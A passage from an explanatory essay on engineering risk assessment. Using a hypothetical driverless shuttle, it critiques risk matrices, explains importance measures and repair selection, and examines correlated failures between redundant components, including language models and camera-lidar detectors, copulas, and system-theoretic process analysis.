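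Severity in the formula depends only on the harm's duration and speed of onset, not on the number of people harmed. A crash that kills one passenger and a crash that kills thirty are both permanent and instantaneous, so both get the maximum severity of 4. Frequency can raise a score by at most a factor of four, even if one hazard occurs a million times as often as another. A developer who used the score to choose between repairs could therefore spend the money on the smaller risk.

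### How a matrix can put risks in the wrong order

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They give some pairs the same rating even though one risk is far larger, and in other pairs they rate the smaller risk higher.

Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce spill is rated negligible in severity and given medium priority, while the 10-pound spill is rated marginal or critical and given high priority. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. The example assumes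 that damage depends on the total amount spilled. If a 10-pound pool could catch fire and an ounce could not, the matrix's ranking might be correct.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why choosing better priorities for the cells can't remove the problem. If probability and severity are drawn as the two sides of a square, each from 0 to 1, and risk is their product, then all points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity must be matched by a lower probability. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curves cut across them. Each side of an edge therefore has some points with higher risk than some points on the other side.

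Cox therefore set weaker conditions than a perfect ranking. He required every risk in a red (top-priority) cell to exceed every risk in a green (lowest-priority) cell. He also required a gradual rise in probability and severity to pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. Finally, equal risks had to have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

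Even this matrix misorders some risks. A hazard with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.3 has a risk of 0.285 and lies in the left column, which is green. A hazard with a probability and severity of 0.35 has a risk of about 0.12 and lies in the yellow centre cell. The second hazard therefore ranks higher, although its risk is less than half as large.

Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when their severity tends to fall as their probability rises. This pattern is common. Minor bumps, for example, happen more often than severe crashes. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75, and that a two-by-two matrix rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5 and medium if one is above. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a risk (probability times severity) of 0.14, while one with probability 0.6 and severity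 0.15 is rated medium, with a risk of 0.09. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low.

Matrices with logarithmic scales, which are common in safety engineering, have the same problem. The Ministry of Defence notes that if each band covers a factor of ten, risk can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell. For example, a cell for 1 to 10 deaths and a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per year contains risks from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ deaths per year. The shuttle's planner, needless braking and doors would all fall in the band from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, although the planner causes four times as much harm as the doors.

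The ratings can also be ambiguous. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road vehicles, engineers rate how often a driver meets a situation. Krisper notes that one rank covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that occurs eight times a year could go in either rank. Engineers may also rate exposure by share of driving time instead of frequency, which can change the rank. A lower rank can lower the integrity level a hazard requires, and Krisper estimates that moving a borderline hazard from the strictest level to the next halves the development effort. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may choose estimates, consciously or not, that keep a risk out of the cells that managers examine closely.

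### Matrices for screening

Defenders of risk matrices usually say they are for screening, which means quickly sorting a long list of hazards into those that need detailed analysis and those that can wait. The Ministry of Defence recommends them early in a project for this purpose. Julian Talbot (2018) adds that they help keep a risk workshop on track and promote robust discussion, which he considers sometimes more useful than the rating. A team that argues over whether missing a pedestrian is "remote" or "occasional" may discover that nobody has measured how often it happens.

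This defence works for hazards near the top of the list, because detailed analysis will correct their order. It works less well for hazards that the team sets aside. In the three-by-three matrix, the hazard with a risk of 0.285 is green, so a team that analysed only yellow and red hazards would never correct the mistake. A matrix is therefore reasonable for screening if the team analyses doubtful cases and returns to the green cells later.

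This defence of risk matrices does not cover using them to decide whether a system is safe enough. The Ministry of Defence says that matrices are not effective for understanding absolute risk and do not help with total risk, because they present one issue at a time. Krisper would replace them with probability distributions and simulation. This is better when the team has data, but a team with no failure rates would be putting guesses into the simulation, just as it would with a matrix. Cox himself concluded only that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

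### Importance measures

The shuttle's engineers have a formula for the system-level figure, F, so they can rank the shuttle's components directly. Nuclear engineers commonly use two importance measures for this.

Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that involves a failure of the component. For rare failures, it equals the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the component became perfect:

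share = (F − F with the component perfect) ÷ F

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total risk would rise if the component always failed:

factor = F with the component always failing ÷ F

If the two detectors miss pedestrians independently, F is 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A perfect camera detector would report everyone the lidar missed, which would remove the pedestrian hazard (5 × 10⁻⁸). It would also remove the needless braking (2 × 10⁻⁷), so its share of F is 2.5 ÷ 7.5, or 33%. A perfect lidar detector would remove only the pedestrian hazard.

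If the camera detector missed every pedestrian, the lidar detector would be the only protection. The pedestrian hazard would rise to 0.1 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With the other three hazards unchanged, the total would be 5.07 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 68 times its current value. The same calculation applies to the lidar detector.

| Component | Share of total risk | Total per hour if the component were perfect | Rise in total if it missed every pedestrian |
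|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 53% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Camera detector | 33% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 68-fold |
| Door controller | 13% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Lidar detector | 7% | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 68-fold |

The shares add up to about 107% because a joint miss counts towards the shares of both detectors. For the same reason, the camera and lidar detectors' shares add up to 40%, but perfecting both would remove only 33% of the risk. Once the camera detector is perfect, a perfect lidar detector brings no further benefit.

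The table has no factor for the planner or the door controller, because the engineers know only how often these components cause harm, not how often they fail. The factors would be very large, since neither component has a backup. If the shuttle moved into traffic 20 times an hour, always chose too small a gap, and caused serious harm 1 time in 100, it would injure or kill someone every five hours on average.

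The share helps a manager decide what to improve. Even a perfect lidar detector would lower the total only from 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, so a better one would achieve little. The factor identifies components that must not get worse. The lidar detector's share is small only because it works well and the camera detector catches almost everyone it misses. If a manager cut the lidar's maintenance because its share was only 7%, and it began to miss 1 pedestrian in 10, the total would rise to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly six times the limit.

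The factor also helps to set operating rules. While the lidar is out of service, the shuttle causes harm at a rate of 5.07 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To keep the average within 10⁻⁶ per hour, the operator could let the shuttle run without lidar for at most one hour in 200. Under guidance in the American nuclear industry, a component is a candidate for stricter requirements if its share exceeds 0.5% or its factor exceeds 2, so a component with a tiny share can still qualify if its factor is high enough.

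Both measures are only as good as the formula for F. If the detectors tend to miss the same people, the ranking changes.

### When to stop and what to repair next

Some component always ranks first, however safe the system is. If the engineers halved the planner's harm rate, the total would fall to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the camera detector would rank first, with 45% of it. They could keep repairing the top-ranked component for as long as any risk remained.

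The engineers can use the overall limit to decide when to stop. The shuttle needs no repairs to meet the limit of 10⁻⁶, although the operator may still have a legal duty to reduce risk where that is reasonably practicable. If a stricter authority set a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the engineers would have to remove at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. They could then rule out fixing only the door controller and the lidar detector, since making both perfect would remove only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

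Khlaaf's procedure stops when each hazard's index is acceptable, but the total risk may still be too high. Many AI developers also lack a clear definition of acceptable. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the highest risk the developer will accept. Thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only written commitments, so a developer may have stricter limits that it does not publish. But an outsider who knows only that Nvidia's engineers cut a hazard from 49 points to 5 cannot tell whether that reduction was enough.

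The component with the largest share is not always the best one to repair next, because repairs differ in price and in how much they achieve. MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, draws on Cox's work to argue that the choice should rest on both cost and effectiveness. The shuttle's engineers might have these three options, none of which creates new hazards:

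| Repair | Component's rank by share | Cost | Risk removed per hour | Risk removed per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner update | 1 | €2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Anti-glare filter for the camera | 2 | €200,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pressure sensor on the door edge | 3 | €100,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The door sensor removes eight times as much risk per euro as the planner update, although the door controller ranks only third. An operator who wants to reduce risk and has no particular target should buy the sensor first.

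Under the stricter limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, choosing fixes by value for money alone would cost more than necessary. The engineers would buy the door sensor and the filter first, which would leave the total at 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. They would then need the planner update too, bringing the cost to €2.3 million. The planner update and the door sensor alone would bring the total to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ for €2.1 million. The operator may still want the filter, which is much better value than the planner update, but doesn't need it to meet the limit.

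#### Repairs that overlap or succeed together

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, extended his criticism of risk matrices to any method that scores possible repairs individually and funds them from the highest score down until the budget runs out. Such a ranking leaves out how the repairs relate to one another.

Repairs can overlap. Suppose that the engineers could also retrain the camera detector to ignore reflections, for €100,000. By itself this would reduce the risk by 9 × 10⁻⁸, but the filter prevents most of the same false alarms, so retraining after the filter is installed would remove only another 10⁻⁸. With €300,000 to spend, an operator who ranked the affordable repairs by the risk each removes on its own would buy the filter and the retraining, and remove 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Buying the filter and the door sensor instead would cost the same total and remove 1.8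 × 10⁻⁷.

No single list would suit every budget either. With €400,000, the operator does best to buy all three cheap repairs, which together remove 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. With exactly €2 million, the best purchase is the planner update alone, which removes slightly more, 2 × 10⁻⁷, but leaves no money for the repairs.

Cox is mainly concerned with repairs whose benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, suppose a different shuttle causes harm at a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which must be reduced by 3 × 10⁻⁷ to meet its limit. Repairs A and B each have a 60% chance of achieving that reduction, but both depend on the same new camera chip, so either both work or neither does. Repair C has only a 50% chance of achieving the same reduction, but its success doesn't depend on the chip. All three cost the same, and the operator can afford two.

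A ranking would put A and B first, and fixing them would bring the shuttle within its limit with a probability of 60%. The fixes to A and C fail independently, and the shuttle would miss its limit only if both failed, so fixing A and C would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Fixing A and B would remove slightly more risk on average (3.6 × 10⁻⁷ against 3.3 × 10⁻⁷), because it removes twice as much as needed when the chip works. An operator who cares only about average harm should therefore choose A and B, but one who has to meet the limit should choose A and C.

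Cox recommends comparing whole sets of repairs, as an investor compares portfolios. This takes more information than ranking repairs in a list. Twenty possible repairs form about a million sets, which a computer can compare, but someone has to judge which of the 190 pairs of repairs overlap or depend on the same assumption. The shuttle's engineers can do part of this with their formula, by entering the effects of each set of repairs and recalculating F. A developer who has only ratings from 1 to 10 has no such formula and can do little more than check the top of the list for repairs that address the same failure.

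## Components that fail together

The third premise of the argument from component targets to the overall limit is that the developer's model accounts for dependence between failures. So far, the shuttle's total has been calculated as if its two detectors miss pedestrians independently. If they tend to miss the same people, both the total and the ranking change, even though neither detector misses more people than before.

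The total depends on the lidar detector's conditional failure probability, which here is the probability that it misses a pedestrian the camera detector has missed. If the two detectors' misses are independent, this equals the lidar detector's ordinary miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

Suppose instead that the lidar misses 5% of the pedestrians whom the camera misses. Out of a million pedestrians, the camera misses 1,000, and the lidar misses 50 of those. The lidar can still have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 overall, if it misses 950 of the 999,000 people whom the camera detects. Both detectors therefore remain well within their target of 2 misses in 1,000. But the pedestrian hazard now causes harm at a rate of:

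0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is fifty times the earlier figure of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With the other three hazards, the total is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than three times the limit, even though every component on the shuttle meets its target.

The pedestrian hazard now makes up 78% of the risk, and the planner's share drops from 53% to 12.5%. The shares of risk that involve each component change as follows:

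| Component | Share with independent misses | Share if the lidar misses 5% of the people the camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 53% | 12.5% |
| Camera detector | 33% | 84% |
| Door controller | 13% | 3% |
| Lidar detector | 7% | 78% |

An engineer following the first ranking would start with the planner, but even a perfect planner would leave the total at 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The lidar detector, which had seemed hardly worth improving, is now one of the two components that can bring the shuttle within its limit. If nothing else changed, it would have to miss no more than 6 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera misses to meet that limit.

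Dependence has such a large effect here because harm requires both detectors to fail. It can matter much less when one failure is enough to cause harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a driverless car whose driving policy, the software that decides how to drive, fails more often after the perception system has failed. In one simulated experiment, the policy's failure rate was 0.001 after a perception failure and 10⁻⁶ after a correct detection. Most policy failures still followed correct detections, because perception failures were so rare.

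### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several components fail. A power cut could disable both of the shuttle's detectors, for example, and so could mud thrown up by a passing truck. Reliability engineers often describe such failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, strikes all the redundant components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two components that each fail with probability p:

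P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 9 × 10⁻⁷. Almost all joint failures therefore come from common causes, and the result is nearly the same as in the shuttle example.

Under this model, more redundancy may also achieve little. If the shuttle had a third detector with the same miss rate and all misses were independent, the three would miss the same pedestrian once in a billion encounters. With a β of 5%, they would do so about 5 times in 100,000, almost as often as two detectors would. With two detectors, halving both miss rates would cut independent joint misses to a quarter but only halve those from common causes.

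β is hard to estimate. For redundant hardware, IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating it, with items such as cable separation and maintenance staff training. Engineers can't use such a checklist to estimate how often two learned models will both miss the same person in dark clothing. The beta-factor model is also crude for three or more components, because it doesn't account for causes that disable only some of them.

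### Why separately built programs fail together

Mud and power cuts are physical causes that affect several components, but programs can fail together even when they share no hardware and their authors have never met. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three or five mediocre programs could make a very reliable system.

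Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, and their instructors told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

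The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Failures were strongly dependent between some pairs. A program from California that failed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases overall failed in all 323 cases where one program from Virginia failed.

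Several faults came from misunderstandings that programmers shared. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line when checking for this. Versions that shared a fault did not always fail together. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times.

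Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the result might not extend to other applications, but they note that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

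#### Inputs of varying difficulty

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why independent development does not lead to independent failures. Imagine all the programmers who might write a program, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose version would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a randomly chosen version. If two versions are chosen at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

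P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

The variance in failure probability across inputs is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If some inputs are harder than others, two versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers had no contact.

The shuttle's 5% can arise in the same way. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians step out in heavy rain, that each detector misses 5% of these people, and that neither misses anyone else. Each detector then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Even if their misses in the rain are independent, both miss a given pedestrian with probability 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The lidar therefore misses 5% of the people whom the camera misses, because those people are all out in the rain.

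Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. If the versions each fail twice in 10,000 cases and fail independently, five are enough. With a plausible spread of difficulty, seventeen are needed. They had no measurements of θ and chose the spread themselves, so the seventeen is only an illustration. They also found that adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of all programmers go wrong.

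Their theorem concerns the average over many random pairs of versions. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, which is better than failing independently, so engineers have a reason to look for such pairs.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

People have begun to experiment with N-version programming again because language models have made programs so easy to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also use several models to answer the same question or to check one another. This helps only if different models make different mistakes.

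*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

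Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people working independently would also tend to pick the same ones. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so it is not a conditional failure probability. The figure matters most in systems that accept an answer when two models agree on it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure that covers both how often two models err together and how often they then give the same answer.

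Other researchers report correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and are 0 for independent failures. If two components have the same low failure probability, the correlation between their failures almost equals the conditional failure probability. The correlation in the shuttle example is only about 0.05, but that is enough to make the shuttle exceed its limit.

The correlations between language models are much higher. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two answers was better. They were right 89% of the time on average, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.44. By the usual formula for averaging correlated estimates, six such judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough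 estimates of quantities. Removing the questions whose reference answers looked wrong made little difference.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The real difference is probably smaller, because the people and the models answered different questions. Surprising events also push every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing in common would have somewhat correlated errors.

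None of these correlations can be used directly in the shuttle's formula, because they come from models that got a large fraction of questions wrong. The shuttle's detectors miss only 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and correlations may differ when failures are that rare. Still, the results make independence a poor default assumption for learned components.

#### What predicts shared errors

Models from the same developer are only modestly more likely to share errors, and in some tests there is little or no difference. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points where they could measure it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between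 them on a mixed set of questions, and almost no difference on a harder set. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading judges from different providers have a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. Among the small models that estimated quantities, members of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

Accuracy seems to matter more. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests this happens because, once models can answer the easy questions, their remaining errors fall on questions that are hard for all of them. Some of those questions may have wrong official answers, in which case the best models will be marked wrong together for answering correctly. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because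 on a second set of comparisons the leading judges lost most of their advantage in accuracy, while the correlation between their errors hardly changed.

Shared training data is another likely cause of shared failures, since developers draw on much of the same public text. But they rarely disclose exactly what they used, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other causes.

Shared errors also distort testing. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. A developer who relied on such a judge would underestimate a component's failure rate.

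### Cameras and lidar

A camera and a lidar differ more than two language models do, because they measure different physical quantities. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) claims that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors, and that dangerous misses are likely to be approximately independent.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide measurements. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted which of them found each labelled object:

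| Objects | Both found it | Only the camera | Only the lidar | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |

The lidar detector missed 51% of all pedestrians, but 64% of those the camera detector missed. This is partly because distant people are hard for both sensors to detect. But the two detectors' misses were still correlated within 10 metres of the vehicle, where the lidar detector missed 16% of all objects and 28% of those the camera detector missed.

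These figures are not miss rates per encounter, because many of the pedestrians were far away or partly hidden, and a detector that missed someone in one frame may have found them in the next. The figures also depend on the pair of detectors, so they can't confirm the shuttle's 5%. But they are evidence against assuming that two detectors are independent just because one uses light from the scene and the other uses a laser.

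### Making components more different

If two components work in different ways, different inputs can be hard for each. For example, low sun can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. For such components, a covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It measures whether inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two components fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

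Using different sensors brings the shuttle closer to this ideal, and Cao and colleagues found some evidence that their weaknesses differ. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. But some faults can affect the system whatever mix of sensors it uses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can also make the system misjudge where objects are while each sensor still appears to be working normally.

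Giving components different data is a less reliable way to make them fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes experiments in which neural networks classified three-dimensional digits seen from different directions. The preliminary results showed that independent failures can't be assumed even when networks get their data from different sources. However, digits are much simpler than street scenes, and the networks did not have physically different sensors.

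Researchers have also tried varying the method. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models turn a description of a programming task into a formal specification, and a solver checks whether two such specifications mean the same thing. If both are wrong in the same way, the check passes by mistake. Writing the two in different formal languages reduced the rate of matching errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another, so more than half of the matching errors remained on each set.

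Choosing components because they fail differently can also mean choosing worse ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and models with openly available weights, but the open models were less accurate. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models and found that, on hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a better one. The shuttle's detectors can't outvote each other, because it brakes if either one reports a person. But a weak extra detector would probably cause more false alarms, and needless braking already injures passengers.

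### Measuring joint failures

The most direct remedy is to run both detectors on the same pedestrians and count how often both miss. The engineers can then use the joint miss rate in their formula without assuming independence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes an example in which two detectors each find 85% of vehicles and both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time. The 2% figure assumes that the detectors miss independently (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225), and the template calls for test results to support that assumption. If the second detector missed 30% of the vehicles that the first one missed, the joint miss rate would be 4.5%. To detect this difference, the engineers would have to record both detectors' results for each vehicle rather than test the detectors separately.

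Counting joint misses requires a separate record of which people were present. If the shuttles log only people reported by at least one detector, the log will contain no joint misses, however many there were. For the separate record, engineers need human labels, another sensor or staged encounters with known pedestrians, but each of these may miss or leave out the hardest cases. Like any miss rate, the count holds only for the conditions in which the engineers collected it.

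Joint failures are also rare, so counting enough of them may take more testing than anyone can do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that software versions fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems require. They also consider the theoretical arguments for independence too weak to justify it.

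### Bounds and copulas

If engineers haven't measured the joint rate, they can calculate the worst case. Two detectors can't both miss a pedestrian more often than the better one does alone, so the shuttle's joint miss probability is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for any kind of dependence, but it allows a total as high as that of the shuttle without its lidar, about fifty times the limit. The engineers would need far better detectors to show from this bound that the shuttle meets its limit.

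A copula gives a figure between independence and the worst case. It is a function that combines the separate probabilities of several events into a joint probability, so engineers can model the dependence between components separately from each component's own failure rate. For two detectors with miss probabilities p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = C(p₁, p₂)

The copula C is the product p₁ × p₂ when misses are independent and the smaller of p₁ and p₂ in the worst case. The widely used Gaussian copula assumes each pedestrian has a hidden difficulty score for each detector. The scores follow a bell curve, and a detector misses everyone whose score is above its threshold. The more closely the two scores correlate, the more often both detectors miss the same person.

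This hidden correlation differs from the correlation between the misses themselves. For the shuttle, a correlation of 0.05 between misses corresponds to a hidden correlation of almost 0.5, so an engineer who entered 0.05 as the hidden correlation would underestimate joint misses by a factor of about 30. Chen admits making this mistake in an earlier version of his analysis, where it made the models' joint failures seem 32 times as common as predicted.

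Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Even with the right correlation, two Gaussian copulas predicted only 2.1% and 2.3%, and a copula that allows for more joint failures in extreme cases predicted 2.6%. With so few problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and a handful of errors in the answer key would change the result considerably. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right, but every model failed on ten of them when the answer options were removed. Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because when models can guess from a short list, one of them will usually be right by luck.

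In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend copulas for failures that occur together across several AI systems, but warn that choosing the right one can be difficult. They also describe Bayesian networks, diagrams that link events to their causes with conditional probabilities. Such a network could include rain as a cause of both detectors' misses, which would show the engineers what to repair. But someone has to know the causes, and a network that left out the umbrellas or dark clothing that confuse both detectors would still give too low a probability that both miss.

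With three or more components, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough to determine how often all of them do. Suppose the shuttle gets a radar detector that also misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and each pair of detectors misses the same person 5 times in 100,000. All three may miss the same people in those cases, so the radar prevents no harm and the total stays at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Or one detector may always see the person the other two miss, which removes the pedestrian hazard and brings the total down to 7 × 10⁻⁷. Both possibilities fit the data on pairs, so the engineers have to count how often all three miss the same pedestrian.

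## Harm from interactions between components

The fourth premise of the argument from component targets to the overall limit is that harm occurs only when a component fails. If this premise is false, a system can exceed its limit even when every component meets its target and the engineers have counted every joint failure correctly.

According to the accepted explanation, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because of an interaction between its legs and its software, although both had met their requirements. The legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for such legs. The software then switched off the engines because its specification defined those signals as a sign that the lander was on the ground.

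### Why reliable parts are not enough

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the lander in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to argue that safety is a property of the whole system. A system is safe if it does not cause accidents, and she argues that reliable components, meaning ones that rarely fail, are neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

A system can be safe without reliable parts if its designers make failures harmless. If a shuttle's lidar broke down every week but the shuttle stopped safely each time, the passengers would only be late. Leveson also notes that operators have often prevented accidents by being unreliable, ignoring a procedure that did not fit the situation, while the operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and had an accident. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher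 pressure and may do more damage.

Leveson applies the same argument to organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who normally checked them had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did, and the captain had no indicator light for the doors. The designers had left the car deck undivided so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, but this also let water run to one side. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open.

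This case is a less clear example than the lander, because a sleeping crewman is a component failure if people count as components. But the undivided deck, the schedule and the missing light helped turn one man's mistake into a disaster, and a list of component failures would not include them.

Developers test components against written requirements, and the lander's software would have passed such a test. One could still argue that the software failed, because it was meant to switch off the engines after landing. But this counts every mistake in a requirement as a component failure. The premise would then be true by definition, and engineers could no longer tell from component tests whether a component had failed.

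Interactions between ordinary equipment can also cause harm. Suppose the door controller on a second shuttle opens the doors whenever the shuttle is stationary and a passenger presses the button, and the planner stops the shuttle for any obstacle. If the shuttle stops in the middle of the road behind a parked van, a passenger can step out in front of a cyclist. Both components meet their requirements, so a formula that adds up component failures leaves out the risk of this injury.

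### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson considers FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis, and thinks fault trees are inadequate if they focus on component failures. She and John Thomas developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA treat an accident as a loss of control, and ask which actions by people, software or organisations could lead to harm, whether or not anything has failed.

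Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to the development and use of three AI systems. One is a Dutch model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system.** One loss is the death or injury of a baby, and one hazard is that the doctor makes a wrong diagnosis. The boundary encloses what the people or machines under study can control.
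2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what controls what, by which actions, and what feedback comes back. A doctor who may ignore the sepsis alarm controls its use. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, the alarm system partly controls the doctor.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts ask in what circumstances it would be hazardous to take it, to omit it or to take it at the wrong time. Ordering a blood test too late is one example.
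4. **Find the loss scenarios.** The analysts look for reasons why someone might take the unsafe action. A doctor who does not understand why the alarm went off might order the wrong test.

The analysts then turn the scenarios into safety requirements. For the second shuttle, the unsafe action is opening the doors away from a bus stop, which can happen because the door controller receives the shuttle's speed but not its location. The engineers could require the planner to send it a signal when the shuttle is at a stop.

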